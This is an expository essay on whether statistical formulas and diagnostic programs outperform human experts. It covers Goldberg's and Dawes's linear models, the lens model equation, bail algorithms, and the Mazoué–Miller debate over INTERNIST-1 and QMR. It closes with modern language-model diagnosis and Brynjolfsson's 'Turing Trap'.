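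In the mortgage office, the lender might take 300 of its underwriter's old files and record each applicant's income, savings, years of trading and missed payments, and how risky the underwriter thought the applicant was, from one to ten. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights for the four facts that bring their weighted sum as close as possible to his ratings. It doesn't use any information about whether the 300 borrowers repaid. To rate the electrician, the lender multiplies each of her four figures by its weight and adds the results.

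This is output imitation, but the formula can still be more accurate than the underwriter. The underwriter is sometimes tired or distracted, and might give the same file a four on Monday and a six on Friday. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, pointed out that random errors like these can only make a person's judgements less accurate. The formula keeps the underwriter's general policy and applies it the same way every day.

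### The lens model equation

The formula also loses something, because a weighted sum can't capture everything a skilled person does. The *lens model equation*, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd developed and Tucker put into its usual form in 1964, shows when the gain outweighs the loss. It uses correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation.

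r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's predictions and what actually happened. The facts the judge works from are called *cues*.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes | 0.6 |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own judgements | 0.7 |
| G | How closely the predictions of those two weighted sums agree | 0.8 |
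| C | How closely the parts that the two sums fail to predict agree | 0 |

The first term of the equation is the accuracy the judge gets from weighing the cues. *G* is high if his weights have much the same effect as the best weights. The second term is the accuracy he gets in other ways, for example by noticing that two facts matter only in combination. If *C* is zero, his departures from his own formula do not help predict the outcome.

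With the numbers in the table, the judge scores

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

His model always follows its own weights, so its *Rs* is 1 and the second half of the equation disappears. It scores

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The judge can still beat his model if the second half makes up the difference of 0.144. There, *C* is multiplied by √(1 − 0.36) × √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.57, so *C* must be more than 0.144/0.57, or about 0.25.

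A careful judge can have an *Rs* of 0.7. The life-insurance underwriters' rule about applicants with both a history of mental problems and no job was consistent, but it would lower their *Rs*. If the rule was sound, it would also raise their *C*. We need experiments, not just the equation, to find out whether people's departures from a simple formula are mostly insight or mostly noise.

### Twenty-nine psychologists

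Goldberg tested this on a task that many psychologists believed required reading the pattern of scores as a whole rather than adding them up. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* started the comparison of experts with formulas, had collected personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile had 11 scores, and each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Using only the profiles, 29 clinical psychologists had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic.

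Goldberg modelled each psychologist by fitting a weighted sum to their ratings, then compared both the ratings and the model with the diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models had an average of 0.31. The model's correlation was higher for 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg built the models from only a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 79 per cent of the comparisons.

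The psychologists had some valid knowledge that their formulas missed. Their average *C* was 0.08, but they would have needed about 0.13 to match the formulas, given the other averages Goldberg found. In one of the seven groups of patients, *C* averaged 0.19 and *G* only 0.24, and the psychologists beat their formulas by 0.20 to 0.13. So people can outperform their own formulas when their weights are poor and they see something valid in the pattern that the formulas miss.

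The gain from 0.28 to 0.31 is small, and Goldberg found a bigger one without any modelling. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Fitting a formula to that average lowered the score slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove. But pooling takes more work, because every psychologist has to judge every patient. A model needs only one psychologist to judge a limited number of cases, and can then be used without him.

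Goldberg proposed the method only for cases where good records of outcomes don't exist. Where they do, he thought people should fit the formula directly to the outcomes and spend their own effort finding new cues and better ways to combine them. In his data, the best weighted sum reached 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. Testing the sum on the same patients used to fit it gave it an advantage, but a much simpler formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others still reached 0.44.

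### Random weights do nearly as well

Goldberg's explanation for his result was that the model distils a judge's policy and removes the noise. If that is the full explanation, the judge's weights should be better than weights from another source. Dawes (1979) reported a test of this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He and Bernard Corrigan kept the same cues, put them on a common scale, and fixed in advance whether each counted for or against the outcome. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, ten thousand times for each of five data sets. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

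The table shows the average correlation with the true outcomes.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
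| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges in every row, as Goldberg would expect. But random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better than both, so any value in the judges' policies didn't come from the exact weights.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases in a similar order. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first twice as heavily as the second still correlates at 0.8 with one that does the reverse. The correlation is usually higher when the cues tend to rise together. Equal weights can beat weights fitted to real outcomes when there are few cases to learn from. For the professors' ratings, weights fitted to half the students scored only 0.38 when Dawes tried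 them on the other half.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to consider and at knowing whether each one raises or lowers the expected outcome, but bad at combining them. He cited a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival. Similarly, in Pathfinder, pathologists recorded the features and the program combined them.

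Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby had asked 43 loan officers to predict, from five financial ratios, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time on average, and their models 72 per cent. Goldberg then noticed that some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which can distort a weighted sum. After he rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. His reanalysis supports the general finding, but it also shows that the result can depend on how skilfully someone builds the model. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the right answer for 80 per cent of the firms, which was better than the average for the officers or their original models.

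### How general the advantage is

Broader studies compare people with any fixed procedure for combining information, including formulas fitted to outcomes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled such studies on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest they had no large advantage in accuracy, so the case for using them there depends on their being cheaper and more consistent.

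A formula's advantage also depends on the conditions under which people are tested. An experiment by Dressel and Farid suggested that ordinary people predict whether a defendant will reoffend as accurately as statistical algorithms do. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated it under similar conditions. But algorithms were more accurate than people on three other sets of data. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told immediately after each answer whether they were right. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more facts about each defendant. Courts are closer to these harder conditions, since a judge who releases someone may wait months to learn what happened, or never find out.

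This research was relevant to builders of expert systems. Clark (1992), in *Human Expertise, Statistical Models, and Knowledge-Based Systems*, concluded that statistical models had proved more accurate than experts once the right variables were known. Some expert systems had also outperformed human experts. Clark thought that rules and statistics complement each other, which fits Dawes's division of labour. Rules can record which variables an expert looks for, and a statistical model can add them up.

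### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for sometimes ignoring a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should predict that he'll stay at home. No formula will include a term for broken legs, because they are too rare among cinema-goers for anyone to have thought of adding one.

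The electrician might have a signed two-year contract to maintain a hospital's wiring. This would make her income much safer than eighteen months of trading suggests, but the form has no box for it. An underwriter who reads the contract has valid knowledge that isn't in the formula, and this raises his *C*.

The classic experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the 11 scores that the formula used, so they had no chance to find a broken leg. Dawes's claim that people had never beaten statistics was likewise limited to cases where both used the same codable information. An underwriter who meets the applicant has more information than that, although much of it may be worthless. Dawes doubted that a half-hour interview adds anything to years of grades.

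He also pointed out that making an exception for one applicant can hurt another. A university that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent must turn away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. A lender with a limited amount to lend faces the same problem when it makes an exception for the electrician. This is a good argument for examining every file equally carefully, but it doesn't justify ignoring the contract once the underwriter has seen it. The objection is strongest for facts that are rare, easy to verify and nearly decisive. A vague feeling that an applicant is reliable has none of these qualities, and people who are allowed to overrule a formula often do so for reasons no better than that.

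### Copying a bias along with the policy

A model of a judge removes only the judge's inconsistent errors. If the underwriter always marks down self-employed applicants more than their repayment records justify, that bias is part of his policy and the formula will copy it. It may even apply the bias more reliably than he does, because he sometimes forgets to. Goldberg quoted a 1965 warning to this effect by Cronbach and Gleser. A formula fitted to several judges can average out their individual quirks, but it will keep any misconception they all share.

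Fitting the formula to outcomes helps, but people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. If the office had never lent to anyone self-employed, there would be no data on how such borrowers repay. The underwriter's inconsistency is useful here because he approves some self-employed applicants on his lenient days, and their repayments show whether his usual caution is right.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* develops this idea into a mathematical model and tests it in a field experiment on hiring software engineers. In the model, an algorithm can overcome a bias if the human decisions it learns from are noisy enough, and the larger the bias, the less noise it needs. Removing a bias completely takes extreme conditions, so a partial reduction is more realistic. Inconsistency therefore makes people's decisions more useful for training an algorithm, even though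 it makes them worse judges, provided that someone records the outcomes.

### Bail

The missing outcomes are a serious problem in American bail decisions, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, but they could observe crimes only by defendants whom judges had released. If the judges had jailed people for good reasons that were missing from the data, such as something a defendant said in court, jailed and released defendants who looked alike on paper would have been different. An algorithm that treated them as alike could seem better than the judges simply because of this mistake.

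Researchers can avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90 of a similar 100. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release. They can remove the 20 that the algorithm rates most dangerous, as if it had jailed them, which leaves 70, the same number the strict judge released. If these 70 committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 70, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

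Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in a policy simulation that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and it was possible to reduce racial disparities at the same time. These are upper figures, and they depend on some assumption about how people whom the judges had jailed would have behaved if released. The simulation also didn't test what happens when a real judge sees the algorithm's prediction and may ignore it.

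The study also repeated Goldberg's comparison on a far larger scale. A model fitted to the judges' own decisions did better than the judges. The researchers concluded that the judges' inconsistency outweighed the benefit of whatever they learned in the courtroom. A judge may, for example, be in a bad mood or give too much weight to how a defendant looks.

But some of the judges' errors are consistent. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan studied 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. A model of such a judge would repeat those mistakes, while a formula fitted to outcomes could correct them. Rambachan told The Jerusalem Post that the effect of replacing people depends on whether their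 mistakes in using the available information outweigh the benefit of any private information they have. The lens model equation describes a similar trade-off, but Rambachan is concerned with systematic mistakes, while Goldberg was concerned mainly with random ones.

Judges may also want to treat racial groups equally, or may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Kleinberg and colleagues insisted that anyone using such a tool should state what it is meant to achieve.

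### Predicting choices and modelling reasoning

A formula that predicts an underwriter's ratings accurately does not necessarily show how he thinks, and the psychologists who developed the method were mostly careful not to claim that it does. Paul Hoffman called the formulas *paramorphic*, meaning that they simulate a judge's results without describing the mental steps that produced them.

The ellipses in Dawes's table show why he was right to be careful. In that experiment, by Yntema and Torgerson, people had to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had set each value by multiplying these features in pairs and adding the products:

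value = ij + jk + ik

Yet adding the three features with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the experimenters had used addition. Similarly, a person's judgements could fit a weighted sum almost perfectly even if the person did not reach them by adding.

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, has revived the question. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on psychological experiments written out as text. Given the text of an experiment, Centaur predicts what a participant will choose. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) put the training data at over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They also report that Centaur did better than all the specialised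 models that psychologists had built for individual tasks.

Binz and colleagues first called Centaur a unified model of human cognition, but toned down the claim in the published paper. Orr and colleagues praise the collection of data but argue that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. A theory of memory explains how memory works and so rules some things out, such as memories that get easier to recall over time. Centaur does neither, and Orr and colleagues think that if its makers had trained it on data from imaginary people with backwards memories, it would probably have learned to predict them too. It also doesn't specify how long any mental step should take, and it stops learning once its training ends, whereas people keep learning.

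They also point out that many of the original participants looked at images and responded under time pressure, while Centaur reads a description of the task. Its developers had not yet tested whether people given the text version would respond in the same way.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also challenges the inference that a model that reproduces people's behaviour shares their mental mechanisms. It acknowledges the most interesting evidence for Centaur, that the model's internal representations seem to become more like human patterns during training, without being trained to do so. This is better evidence than predicted choices alone because it concerns what happens inside the model. But two systems can represent a task in related ways and still use those representations differently. A stronger test would be to change something that affects human reasoning, such as the time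 allowed or the load on memory, and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way without training on examples of that change.

Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. A lender that wants sound loans would have little use for a model that accurately predicts people's mistakes, but a researcher might want one, and so might someone trying to work out what an unconscious patient would have chosen. If the lender refuses the electrician and she asks why, it will have trouble answering. Two formulas could match the underwriter's past ratings almost equally well, with one putting most of the weight on her short trading history and the other on her missed payment, so his ratings might not show which had counted against her.

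## The 1990 debate over diagnosis without doctors

If a formula judges better than the person it was modelled on, keeping that person in charge needs a justification. James Mazoué made this argument about doctors in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* in 1990. He rejected what the debate called the *Standard View*, held by most people who built diagnostic programs, that a program may help a doctor but can't replace one. Randolph Miller, a doctor who had worked since 1973 on one of the best-known diagnostic programs, defended the view in the same journal.

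### Mazoué's case for replacing the diagnostician

Mazoué began with the many kinds of error doctors make in diagnosis. He then claimed that collecting the data for a diagnosis is independent of the intellectual task of making it. A nurse could take the history, a doctor could feel the abdomen, a laboratory could test the blood, and a program could work out what was wrong. He called this "human-assisted computer diagnosis", reversing the usual arrangement in which the computer assists the human.

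He argued that if programs prove more accurate, more reliable and more cost-effective than doctors, it would be unethical to keep the doctor's traditional role. Some patients would then suffer, for the sake of custom, from mistakes that a program would have avoided.

The case for diagnosis without doctors depends heavily on whether gathering evidence can be separated from reasoning about it. A computer in 1990 couldn't see that a patient was pale or hear that he was frightened. If only someone who gathers the evidence first-hand can diagnose well, then even a program that reasoned perfectly could not have done so.

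### Miller's reply

Miller thought this picture of diagnosis was wrong. In an earlier reply, which he quotes in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects* (Miller, 2010), he wrote that diagnosis includes "eliciting a portion of the patient's life story". The doctor finds out how the patient lived before the illness, how the illness has changed that life, and what the patient makes of it. This may take weeks, and sometimes the doctor has to try a treatment and see whether the patient responds.

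Suppose a man of sixty complains that he is always tired. His doctor asks how he sleeps and learns that his wife died in the spring. The doctor might suspect grief and stop there, but the man looks pale, so she asks whether his stools have been black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. He says yes, and she orders a blood count. Nobody could have collected the data first and passed it on for diagnosis, because the doctor chose each question based on what she had already heard and seen.

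Collecting all possible information doesn't avoid the problem either. In a later textbook chapter, *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller points out that some tests, such as taking a sample of the liver, can injure or kill the patient. Doctors have to judge when they have enough information to justify the important diagnoses and when to start treatment, which may be before there is a diagnosis. For example, emergency staff give oxygen to a breathless patient without waiting to learn the cause.

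This is a good argument against Mazoué's division of labour, because it shows that whoever gathers the evidence must already be diagnosing. But Miller also needed to show that this has to be a person, and the objection wouldn't apply to a machine that could do both jobs.

Miller also argued that efficient and ethical diagnosis requires broad knowledge of people as well as diseases, and that the programs of the day didn't justify Mazoué's optimism. His chapter gives an example of how a program's accuracy can mislead. The abdominal pain program by de Dombal and his colleagues, which did better than expert physicians, chose from a short list of mostly surgical conditions. It would have diagnosed a patient with lead poisoning as having "nonspecific abdominal pain". This was correct within the program's categories, but the patient could have died of the poisoning, so someone had to know when the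 program was the wrong one to use.

### How INTERNIST-1 reached a diagnosis

Miller knew the programs' weaknesses from his own work on INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program meant to cover all of internal medicine. Its medical expert was Jack Myers, a famous diagnostician with a photographic memory who spent 20 hours a week in the library. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, had Myers think aloud over hard cases and analysed his logic so that the program could imitate his reasoning process. The first version also reasoned from the causes of disease, but the team abandoned it after a year because search time grew exponentially with the number of findings.

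The next version relied on disease profiles. Myers didn't trust even his own memory when compiling them, and included a finding only if two separate groups had reliably reported it. By 1982 there were more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 possible findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) described how the program used them.

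Each finding in a profile had a rating for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. A third rating, the same for every disease, gave how badly the finding needs an explanation. The program turned these ratings into points:

| Rating | Gained for a finding that suggests the disease | Lost for an expected finding that is absent | Lost for a finding the disease doesn't explain |
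|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

Suppose a patient has been drinking and has jaundice and a fever. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis rates how strongly these findings suggest the disease at 2, 1 and 0, so the disease gains 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 points. Most patients with the disease lose their appetite, so loss of appetite has a frequency rating of 4. If this patient eats well, the disease loses 15 points. If he also has an unrelated symptom with an importance of 3, the disease loses another 10 points and ends at −10.

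A disease's total mattered only in comparison with the totals of its rivals. The program treated two diseases as rivals if both together explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. It accepted the leading disease once that disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest rival. Until then it asked more questions. If only a few diseases had close scores, it asked whatever would best tell them apart, and if five or more did, it tried to rule some out. Miller and his colleagues considered these strategies an attempt to model what physicians do.

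The test of INTERNIST-1 used 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, with 43 major diagnoses between them. The program got 25 right, the doctors who had treated the patients got 28, and the experts their hospital had invited to discuss the cases got 35. The program named 11 diseases the patients didn't have, and each group of doctors named 13.

That is impressive for such simple arithmetic, but the team had reviewed 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in the program, whereas a doctor's next patient may have a disease that isn't. The program also made mistakes that a medical student would notice. Once it had accepted a disease, it crossed off every finding in that disease's profile and could not undo this, and in six instances it attributed a finding to the wrong cause. It also could not record the order of events. For example,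 pain that starts around the navel, moves to the lower right and is followed within hours by fever suggests appendicitis, but INTERNIST-1 could record that the pain was acute and not how the symptoms developed. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### Dropping the Greek Oracle

A consultation also took 60 to 90 minutes, a problem that better arithmetic would not have solved. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in, and answer questions while the program worked towards a diagnosis. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) partly blamed this ambitious model for the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs, including their own.

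Shortliffe agreed with them in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, although he had helped design MYCIN. He wrote that the oracle model wasted the physician's special skill in observing patients and gave the physician too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

INTERNIST-1 never replaced anyone, and by the definitions used so far it was a support system. But the oracle model gave doctors much the same job Mazoué later proposed, supplying findings to a program that worked out the diagnosis. Miller came to believe that this solved a problem doctors rarely had. Few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case gets hard. They get stuck at one step and can usually finish alone once they are past it.

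In the mid-1980s Miller, Masarie and Myers turned the project into Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which ran on a personal computer. It kept the disease profiles and gave the user control. A doctor could use it as an electronic textbook, for example to look up which diseases resemble gout. She could also enter a few puzzling findings and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses within seconds or minutes. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. Or she could propose a diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were missing, and what to check next. QMR still offered a full consultation in the old style.

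In his 2002 lecture *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller called the doctor the system's "pilot" and the program a "catalyst" that helps her past the step where she is stuck. He therefore concluded that researchers should measure how well a doctor does with the program, not how well the program does on cases by itself.

User control didn't make QMR a lasting success. A company began selling it in 1990, but sales eventually faltered. In his history, Miller suggests that the buyers had too little training. He had seen capable physicians fail to use the program productively after an hour's lecture, and many expected it to do things it couldn't and overlooked things it could. He may be right, but he helped design the program, and doctors may also have found that it didn't help enough to be worth the time.

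Other large programs did no better. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), few if any programs were then acting as consultants to physicians. Twelve years later, *Diagnostic Support* (1999) still reported no large diagnostic system in widespread use in internal medicine, even though some performed comparably to experts. Small programs did become common. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) called diagnostic systems "ubiquitous" if one counted the simple ones, and his 2002 lecture names programs that interpret heart traces, blood gases and breathing tests. In these tasks a machine records the data in a standard form, so Mazoué's separation of collecting data from diagnosing nearly holds.

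### Four programs and 105 patients

Four years after the debate, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) published a larger test, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*. They compared QMR with three other internal medicine programs, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases, all based on actual patients. The researchers entered the cases in each program's own vocabulary and got back a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case.

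The programs' proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 per cent, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of a program's suggestions were relevant, but each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and judged relevant once they saw them.

These results fit Miller's position. A program that is often wrong and mostly irrelevant can still be useful if it sometimes reminds an expert of something important. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who can use the relevant information and ignore the rest. The study didn't refute Mazoué's claim about human error, though, because no ordinary doctors worked through the same 105 cases. It also tested the programs alone, which Miller thought was the wrong thing to measure.

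### Which claims evidence can settle

Mazoué and Miller disagreed partly about facts and partly about what diagnosis is, and better machines can only settle the facts.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors often misdiagnose (Mazoué) | Empirical | Comparing diagnoses with later findings |
| Collecting data and diagnosing are separable (Mazoué) | Partly conceptual | What counts as data, and whether divided work does as well |
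| If programs are better, keeping the doctor's role is unethical (Mazoué) | Moral | Arguments about what the role is for |
| Diagnosis is more than attaching a disease label (Miller) | Conceptual | What doctors and patients need a diagnosis for |
| Diagnosis needs knowledge of people (Miller) | Partly empirical | Whether a machine without a human life can do the work |
| Programs aren't good enough (Miller) | Empirical | Tests against doctors |

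Miller never denied that doctors make mistakes. The claims that have aged most are his last one and Mazoué's separation of the two tasks.

### Diagnosing from a case record

Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, have surpassed the programs that Miller knew. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested a system built on such models with 304 cases from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series used to test INTERNIST-1. The system started with a short description of each case and had to request each further fact or test, with every test adding to the total cost. It correctly diagnosed about 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for 21 practising doctors, and spent less on tests.

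The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches. The journal also picks its cases because they are puzzling. None of the patients was healthy, so the test couldn't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. But the design addresses part of Miller's objection, because the system had to decide what to find out next instead of only making a diagnosis from a complete list of findings.

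But another language model answered its questions from the written case file. Somebody had already noticed the rash and felt the spleen.

### Taking the history

Most of the evidence in ordinary medicine comes from talking to the patient. *Evaluation of a Medical Interview-Assistance System Using Artificial Intelligence for Resident Physicians* cites an earlier finding that the history alone led to the final diagnosis in 76 per cent of cases. A program that could take a history well would therefore have most of the information it needs to make a diagnosis.

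Google built AMIE, a language model trained to interview patients and diagnose them. In a study published in 2025, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text message, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who reviewed the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including how well it explained things and whether it seemed to care.

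This is the most direct challenge to Miller, because AMIE both collected the information and made the diagnosis, and it seemed at least competent with people. But text messages suit a language model, while doctors are used to seeing and examining their patients. The patients were also actors following scripts, so they won't forget when the pain began or hide their drinking from a relative in the room, as real patients might.

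Oxford researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models that read the scenarios directly named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who discussed the same scenarios with those models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. Users often left out important details and didn't always follow the models' good suggestions. So a high score on complete case descriptions is weak evidence of how well a system will work when an ordinary person has to describe the problem. These were general chatbots, and a system like AMIE, which leads the interview, may do better.

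Mazoué expected people to gather the evidence, because machines couldn't, and machines to draw the conclusions, because they would do it better. Some designers have reversed this division of labour. *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With an Automated Medical History–Taking Device* tested a device for muscle and bone problems that concentrates on taking the history and leaves the diagnosis to a physician. A later version of AMIE interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a doctor must approve before the patient hears them. In these systems a doctor makes the final decision largely because lawmakers and designers want a licensed professional to be accountable for it.

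### Machines that act alone

Regulators have allowed a few machines to make diagnostic decisions themselves. In 2018 the American Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. A member of staff takes the photographs, and the program decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. In the trial that supported its approval, it correctly identified about 87 per cent of the patients who had the damage and about 90 per cent of those who didn't. This closely matches the human-assisted computer diagnosis that Mazoué described. It works because the question is fixed in advance and one kind of picture is enough to answer it, but the program can't detect other signs of illness, such as weight loss.

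Utah began a pilot in January 2026 that lets a program from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the program could renew on its own and pass doubtful cases to a doctor. The pilot excluded strong painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. The program replaces the doctor in renewing a prescription, but a doctor has already made the diagnosis, such as high blood pressure, and chosen the drug.

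Renewing a prescription can still turn into diagnosis. Suppose a woman on a common blood-pressure drug has become pregnant since her last prescription. Some of these drugs can seriously harm the fetus, so the program has to ask about pregnancy, and she has to know she is pregnant and say so. If she mentions only that she has been feeling sick in the mornings, the program should stop and find out why. The pilot's safety depends on how well the program detects when a request is no longer routine.

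### What is left of the Standard View

Miller's claim that programs aren't good enough no longer holds for difficult written cases. It may still hold in a busy clinic, where patients are vague, several problems overlap, and most people have nothing serious. Neither Microsoft's test nor the AMIE study, which used actors, involved real patients. So Miller's rule that researchers should test a system on real patients, in the hands of its users, still applies. Mazoué should have accepted that rule too, since his own argument required evidence that programs were more accurate, reliable and cost-effective.

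Miller was also right that diagnosis is more than assigning a label, but that alone no longer favours doctors. If asking the next question is part of diagnosis, a machine that asks good questions does more of the doctor's job, and there is less reason to have one party interview the patient and another reach the conclusion.

His point about knowing people is harder to dismiss. Suppose a scan shows a shadow on the pancreas of a woman of 88. A biopsy would probably settle whether it is cancer, but she has decided against any treatment and wants to be well enough for her granddaughter's wedding next month. The best course may be to leave the shadow undiagnosed. A test that awards a point for each correct diagnosis would count this as a failure. The example shows that diagnostic accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a machine has handled such a case. It doesn't prove that only a person can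 handle one, since a machine could ask what she wants and take account of her answer.

Mazoué's moral claim also has a gap. Even if a program diagnoses better than a doctor, the doctor shouldn't necessarily step aside, because the two together might do better than the program alone. Trials have to settle whether they do, and the results are mixed. Doctors also traditionally do several jobs, and a machine might be fit to take over one but not the others. Mazoué's argument could justify using a program to identify what the shadow on the scan most likely is, and still leave open who should talk to the woman about whether she wants to know.

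## Does modelling human reasoning lead to replacement or to better support?

Harry Pople and his colleagues designed INTERNIST-1 to reason as Jack Myers did, and it never replaced a doctor. The default-prediction models that mortgage lenders adopted in the 1990s didn't copy anyone's reasoning, but they largely took over the assessment of credit risk from people. So imitating people and replacing them don't always go together. Some economists still think imitation leads to replacement often enough to worry about. Many designers of decision aids have believed nearly the opposite, that a machine can't help people much unless it has some model of how they think.

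### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" as a test of machine intelligence. A machine would pass if nobody could tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argued that this goal has drawn too much effort into *automation*, which means machines that do what people already do. He wanted more *augmentation*, which means machines that let people do things they couldn't do before. His argument has four steps:

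1. A machine that matches a worker's abilities can substitute for the worker. A machine that adds to those abilities makes the worker more valuable.
2. People whom a business can't do without can insist on good pay and a say in decisions. People it can replace lose that bargaining power.
3. The gains then go to those who control the machines, and wealth tends to bring political power.
4. Everyone else depends on the owners' willingness to share and has no means of forcing them to. This is the trap.

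The second step depends on where knowledge is kept. An employee takes his knowledge with him when he leaves, but once someone has written it into a program, the company can own and copy it. The life-insurance underwriter who spent six months explaining his decisions to programmers was turning his expertise into something his employer could keep. Woods (1985) reported in *Cognitive Technologies* that developers of diagnostic programs sometimes dismissed efforts to provide good explanations because users might learn enough to leave and compete with the company.

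Brynjolfsson thinks that researchers, managers and governments push automation too far. Researchers like to copy a human skill because they already know it is possible and useful. Managers find it easier to put a machine into one task than to redesign a business. American tax law favours capital over labour. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

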